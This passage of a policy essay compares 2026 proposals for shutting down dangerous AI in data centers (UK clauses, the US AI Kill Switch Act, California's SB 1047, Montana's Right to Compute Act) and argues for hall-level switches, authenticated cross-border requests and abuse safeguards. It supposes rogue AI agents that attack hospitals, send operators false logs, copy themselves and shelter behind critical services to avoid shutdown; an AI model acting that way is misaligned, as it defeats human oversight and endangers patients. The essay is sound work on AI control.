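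This is a good argument against the idea that a British switch could end a worldwide emergency, because a model needs so little hardware to run that copies abroad could easily survive. The argument is weaker when an agent in a British data center is attacking British hospitals, because stopping it there would still be worth doing. It also doesn't count against secure channels and regular exercises, which would be useful in fires and ordinary outages too.

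By late August, the government had already proposed its own power over risky suppliers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a clause that would let a minister order an organization that runs an essential activity to stop using a supplier's products, or to remove or disable them. The minister must consider the order necessary and its requirements proportionate, which is a stricter test than the one in the last-resort clause. Such an order could make a hospital stop using a dangerous AI system, but the system would keep running. The minister would also have to allow a reasonable period for each step, so the power looks better suited to replacing a supplier over several months than to stopping an agent in ten minutes.

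On October 19, the government proposed another amendment, this time about AI. It is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and keep them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and an industry consultation would come later.

Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, describes it as broader than that in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. By her account, officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer might come under the bill simply because an energy company or a data center used its model. She worries that the amendment would slow access to American models, on which Britain depends. Powers to inspect and test are useful, and an inspector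 might ask to see a shutdown tried, but the equipment would still have to be installed.

### California, 2024 and 2026

California's SB 1047 came closest to requiring granular controls in data centers. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to promptly shut down all the resources that one customer was using to train or run models. Neither the federal bill nor the British clause requires operators to have this ability.

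SB 1047 also required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. When shutting down a model, developers had to take into account, as appropriate, that this could disrupt critical infrastructure. This duty applied at the time of the shutdown, whereas the duty in the federal bill applies when officials write the rule.

But the bill was written with training in mind. It defined a cluster as machines on a fast network with a combined capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 25,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on how one counts operations, or about 35 to 140 MW at 700 chips per megawatt, which is well above the average CoreWeave site. The duty also applied only when a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, so it would not have covered an agent running on a single rack.

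In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. By September 2026 he had come to support some kind of shutdown rules. His executive order of September 18 told state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes to California's AI safety laws within two months, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). One proposal under consideration would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms into frontier models. Another would have independent third parties prepare the companies' safety plans. Both proposals concern developers, but the state's Office of Emergency Services is also involved in the work, and its staff have reason to ask which hospitals would lose service in a shutdown.

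### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who must comply | Smallest unit it names | Protection for bystanders | Testing of the shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large companies that run and sell frontier AI | One account, user or pattern of use | Officials consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule | No drills, but officials verify each order | Introduced July 2026 |
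| NC12 (UK) | Operators of data centers used for AI | One widely deployed AI system | None specific | Regular exercises | Not considered by the Commons as of June 3, 2026 |
| Lords version (UK) | The same operators, plus companies deploying AI on a large scale | One widely deployed AI system, otherwise a data center | None specific | Regular exercises | Proposed by August 26, 2026; government rejected the idea in September |
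| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of the largest models, and operators of very large clusters | One customer's computing resources | Developers consider disruption to critical infrastructure during a shutdown | Yearly outside audits of developers, but no drills | Vetoed September 2024 |

A company could comply with every proposal in the table and still put a frontier model and a hospital's records on the same main switch. A careful official with a duty to consider critical infrastructure might notice the problem, but only after the building had been wired.

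The proposals together contain nearly all the parts of a better rule. SB 1047 would have required operators to be able to cut off a single customer, NC12 would require them to install equipment and hold exercises, and the Kill Switch Act would require transfer to a backup. The missing requirement is that no critical service may depend on a switch that officials would use to stop frontier AI. If Parliament ever passed the last-resort clause, British ministers could add this requirement through regulations, because the clause leaves the choice of equipment to them. In the United States, Homeland Security would probably need to extend its definitions to data center operators first.

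The American timetable would make this harder. The mandatory rule is due 90 days after the bill becomes law, and the voluntary standards on how to shut down an AI system are due 90 days after that. Companies would be working on their shutdown mechanisms before they had seen the standards. They can write new software commands in three months, but rewiring a data hall takes longer, and moving a hospital's systems out of the hall takes even longer.

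## Whether prepared sites would make targeted action lawful and usable

None of the 2026 proposals would make an operator keep a hospital's servers off a frontier model's power switch. An operator who does it anyway may still change what officials can lawfully order. The argument goes like this:

1. An emergency order is lawful only if no less harmful measure would work as well.
2. A less harmful measure counts only if someone can use it at the time.
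3. Nobody can use a control that nobody has built.
4. The design of a site therefore decides which orders can be lawful there.

This is broadly right, but the conclusion is too strong, and some of the steps hold only in certain legal systems.

### How far design decides what is lawful

Courts in Europe and Canada consider whether a less harmful measure was available when they review many kinds of government action, and American courts do something similar when a law restricts a fundamental right. But some emergency powers have no such test. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export-control law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode exposed enormous government power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. A narrower shutdown would have been possible if Anthropic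 had been able to cut off only foreign users, but the lack of that control didn't make the order unlawful.

In other cases officials have too little authority. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system, and that if companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts. A hall switch doesn't give anyone the authority to use it, but it should make a judge's decision easier. A judge ruling at short notice has much less to weigh if the order would stop one 2 MW hall with a single tenant than if it would shut down a building that holds a hospital group's records.

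All this matters most for moderate dangers. Colgan and colleagues expect that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. But in their scenario of a cyber agent extorting money over several weeks, officials would probably want to stay within the law.

Courts can also consider earlier decisions that shaped the options available on the day. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned the operation. A court might similarly ask why a government that had known about shared data centers for years never required a hall switch. Because the Gibraltar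 case was about the right to life, the comparison is strongest where a shutdown would endanger patients.

The conclusion is too strong because a grave enough danger can justify closing a whole building when there is no other way. But officials need less danger, or less evidence of it, to justify using a narrow switch. Suppose an agent will do $200 million of harm if officials' suspicions are correct. Closing the building would do $50 million of harm to other tenants, and stopping one hall would do $1 million. If money were all that mattered, closing the building would make sense only if officials were more than 25 percent sure (50 ÷ 200), while stopping the hall would make sense if they were more than 0.5 percent sure. A court wouldn't reduce patients' safety to dollars, but it would probably accept weaker evidence for the smaller shutdown, so officials could act sooner.

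### Montana's "narrowly tailored" test

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on the lawful private use of computers to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest counts as compelling only if the government can't achieve it through less restrictive means. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this test as strict scrutiny, the toughest standard American courts apply.

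The Act would give little protection to an AI agent that breaks into hospital computer systems, because that isn't a lawful purpose. It would give more protection to the tenants in the other halls. If Montana officials closed the whole building, those tenants could argue that closing one hall would have been enough. Their case would be much weaker if the building had only a main switch.

The Act binds only state and local government and doesn't change federal law. Its definition of a government action lists laws, rules, permits, administrative practices and the like, but not one-off emergency orders, so lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers them. The Act could also hinder preparation, because a state rule requiring operators to install hall switches might itself be a restriction that the state had to justify.

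An earlier version of the Montana bill would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI. The final Act requires only a risk management policy. Montana's test favors narrow shutdowns, but the state dropped a requirement that would have made some of them possible.

### Three users of the same switch

A switch is useful only to someone who knows about it, can reach the person who operates it, and can confirm that it worked. The data center's operator, its host government, and a foreign government differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

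| Who wants to stop the AI | What they know about the site | How they reach the switch | How they confirm the result | What they can do without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which tenant is where, if the records are good | Directly | Meters and staff on site | Stop one account, rack or hall |
| Host government | What the operator or a register tells them | By ordering or persuading the operator | Inspection, or data from the operator | Close the building, or cut its grid connection |
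| Foreign government | Little beyond satellite images and intelligence | By asking the host government | Signs from outside, such as attacks ending | Hack, sabotage or attack the site |

The operator has the easiest legal position because cloud contracts commonly let it suspend a customer who endangers others without first getting a court's permission. It also has the most precise controls. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a commercial product that lets a company halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. But an operator may not want to stop a paying customer, and may not believe anything is wrong if the agent is sending it false logs.

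A host government can overcome an operator's reluctance, but officials first have to reach the right person. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such switches, warns that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's AI might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. Officials with a legal order could skip some of the persuasion, but they would still need a phone number that someone answers at night. Such a line costs little to set up and is easy to test every month.

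An order should also name the equipment. "Open both feeds to hall 3 and keep the cooling on" leaves less room for error than "shut down the AI". If a site is well prepared, most of the details for such an order are already on file when the emergency starts.

### Asking another country to act

A foreign government acting alone can't send an electrician to open a breaker. It might hack the site's control software, which can be precise, but only if its spies got access beforehand. The host country might see the intrusion as an act of war, and the site's staff might mistake it for another rogue agent. Sabotaging a substation, cutting cables or firing a missile requires less knowledge of the site but affects everyone who depends on the site.

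Broader measures would be worse. Vermeer examined ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. He found that disrupting the internet would severely damage essential services and probably still not work fully, because the network has so many alternative routes. An AI program built to hunt down the rogue one would be more selective, but he considers the idea speculative and warns that people might lose control of that program too.

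International law also favors asking the host country first. The UN Charter forbids countries to use force against one another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A separate, narrow plea of necessity can excuse a country for breaking some other obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A country that acts alone doesn't meet this condition if the host has a working hall switch and answers the phone. The plea becomes more plausible if the host ignores the call.

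A government can sometimes take targeted action abroad by giving orders to a company based at home. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to turn off two models worldwide, and the US government might also order Amazon to cut off one customer in Frankfurt. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is partly meant to shield customers from such orders. For those sites, the US government would have to ask a European government to act.

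For a request to work within minutes, the two governments must already have duty officers with the authority to act and a way to authenticate each message. Without authentication, a capable agent could forge a request to shut down a rival or a hospital. Officials on both sides should practice with harmless test requests.

They also need some shared knowledge of which services to protect. No government will give a rival a full map of its hospitals' and banks' servers, but a host government could give each AI site a code and list the cuts that would spare critical services at that site, without naming any tenant. The requesting government could then ask for the hall-level cut at a particular site, and the host could check its own register before agreeing.

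Proof that the AI has stopped is the hardest thing to arrange. A power meter can show that a hall's load has dropped from 25 MW to zero, and the operator can cryptographically sign the reading, but a host that wanted to keep the system running could report false readings or move a copy elsewhere. Inspectors from a neutral country could visit, but not within the first hour. In practice, the requesting government would probably watch whether the attacks on its own networks ended. This would be good evidence about an active cyber agent, but almost no evidence about a model that had stopped any visible activity and might still be running.

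### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents that could one day carry such requests. In talks with Chinese officials on the weekend of September 19 and 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Both governments announced the agreement, which also includes talks on AI's risks and benefits, after President Xi visited Washington a few days later.

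The announcements were short. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the channel a single sentence. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also use different names for the channel's subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" (super intelligence is President Trump's preferred term for AI), while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents".

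In a speech on November 10, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

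The channel as Bessent describes it would let each government warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A shutdown request would usually come from the government whose models were not involved. If an American company's agent, running in Virginia, were attacking hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing might notice before Washington did and want to ask Washington to shut down a data hall. The public statements don't cover such a request or oblige the other government to answer one.

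Distrust between the US and China is another obstacle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on crisis management despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft. The two countries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). It would make sense to connect the military arrangement to the AI alert system being explored, because a government that sees its hospitals' computers failing may not know at first whether the cause is an AI or a foreign military.

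### The duty to separate in wartime

The law of war contains something close to a duty to prepare sites. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians, applies to the side that controls the territory under attack. That side must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians from military operations. Britain and China are parties to the treaty. The United States signed it but has not ratified it.

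When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. A small country with one modern data center might therefore comply while running its army's software beside its hospitals' records. A large country that had just built an AI campus for its army, and then moved hospital records into it, would find that much harder to defend. As Klonowska and Schmitt point out, governments have to do most of the work of separating military and civilian systems in peacetime, because they can't build another data center during an attack.

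Article 58 is only an analogy for most AI emergencies. It applies to armed conflict, and a data center becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would offer a definite military advantage. A data center running a company's cyber agent that extorts money in peacetime doesn't meet that definition. The article is also meant to protect people who live near a target, while a shutdown mainly harms people who depend on the data center's computers, wherever they live.

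Still, it would be a useful model for a peacetime rule. It puts the duty on whoever controls the site and requires more of those who can do more. A peacetime version could require separate switches in every new AI hall, where they cost little, and allow exceptions for old buildings where installing them might cause an outage.

### Hiding behind a hospital

If officials hesitate to stop an AI that shares a main switch with a hospital's records system, a developer could put its AI there on purpose. A government could do the same to protect a national AI project from foreign attack.

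In war, the Protocol forbids using medical units to shield military objectives. A commercial data center that stores patient records probably isn't a medical unit, so the ban may not apply directly. Under the general rules, which still apply, a military objective doesn't become immune because civilians are nearby, but an attacker has to count the expected harm to them even if the defender deliberately put them in danger. The shield may therefore work against an attacker who obeys the law, but it may not stop others, since the Gulf data centers that drones hit in March served banks and government offices.

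In peacetime, sharing a building with services that patients rely on could be a fairly effective way for a developer to avoid a shutdown. A shutdown would harm patients just as much whether the developer chose the building for this protection or for its cheap power, so officials couldn't give patients' interests less weight. Motive would also be hard to prove, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to share buildings.

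The developer loses this protection if the AI's hall has its own switch, or if the hospital has a tested copy of its records in another city. Regulators could also bar operators from moving new critical services into a hall that runs frontier AI. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about motives. A foreign government would gain less from the hall switch, because the host controls it and may be the one using the hospital as a shield.

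### Switches that are too easy to use

A narrow switch makes each mistaken shutdown less harmful, so officials may make more of them. In the example above, stopping one hall was justified even if the chance that its system was dangerous was only 0.5 percent. An official who always acted at that probability would stop about 199 harmless systems for each dangerous one. Public opinion might not restrain such an official. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused.

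Officials might also use the switch to punish or censor. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* describes the Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A government willing to do that might well declare an emergency to shut down a chatbot it dislikes.

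Targeted shutdowns are easier to abuse in one respect, because they can go unnoticed. Closing a whole data center disrupts banks and hospitals and makes the news, so a government needs a good reason to do it. Stopping one newspaper's AI account might attract no attention. Targeted powers therefore need stronger formal safeguards, because public outrage is less likely to restrain their use. Orders could expire after 72 hours unless a judge renews them, and the affected customer could have a right to be told and to appeal. An independent body could publish the number of orders each year. The law should also set a minimum standard of evidence, so that officials can't justify a shutdown just by pointing out that it causes little disruption.

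These safeguards wouldn't stop a government that ignores its own courts. But such a government can already send police to a data center, so the hall switch adds less to its power than it would in a country where officials follow the rules.

Criminals and hostile states might also use the switch. Much of that danger comes from remote control, which a hall switch doesn't need. If a minister has to phone two people at the site, who check the order and open the breakers by hand, an attacker abroad has no remote control to take over. An impostor could still phone, so staff should call back on a number they already have. That might add five minutes, which is too slow for an agent that is copying itself but acceptable in many other cases, especially if staff close the AI hall's network connections while they check.

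The most troubling objection is that isolating AI data centers could make it easier to justify attacking them in a war. If an AI campus stands alone in the desert, with no hospital or bank among its tenants, a rival's lawyers can advise generals that striking it would do little harm to civilians. Some supporters of remote sites want such threats to be credible. Keeping hospitals as tenants to deter an attack would be a poor answer, given what happened in the Gulf, and would use patients as hostages. A separate hall or building in a city avoids much of the problem, because it protects other tenants from a shutdown without making a missile strike seem safe for civilians.

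Low civilian harm doesn't make a peacetime strike lawful, because the UN Charter's ban on force applies even where no one lives. But governments have broken that ban before, and a rival government might break it if it believed a campus was weeks from producing an uncontrollable AI. That government would be less likely to attack if it could ask the host country to shut down one hall and then check that the hall had stopped.
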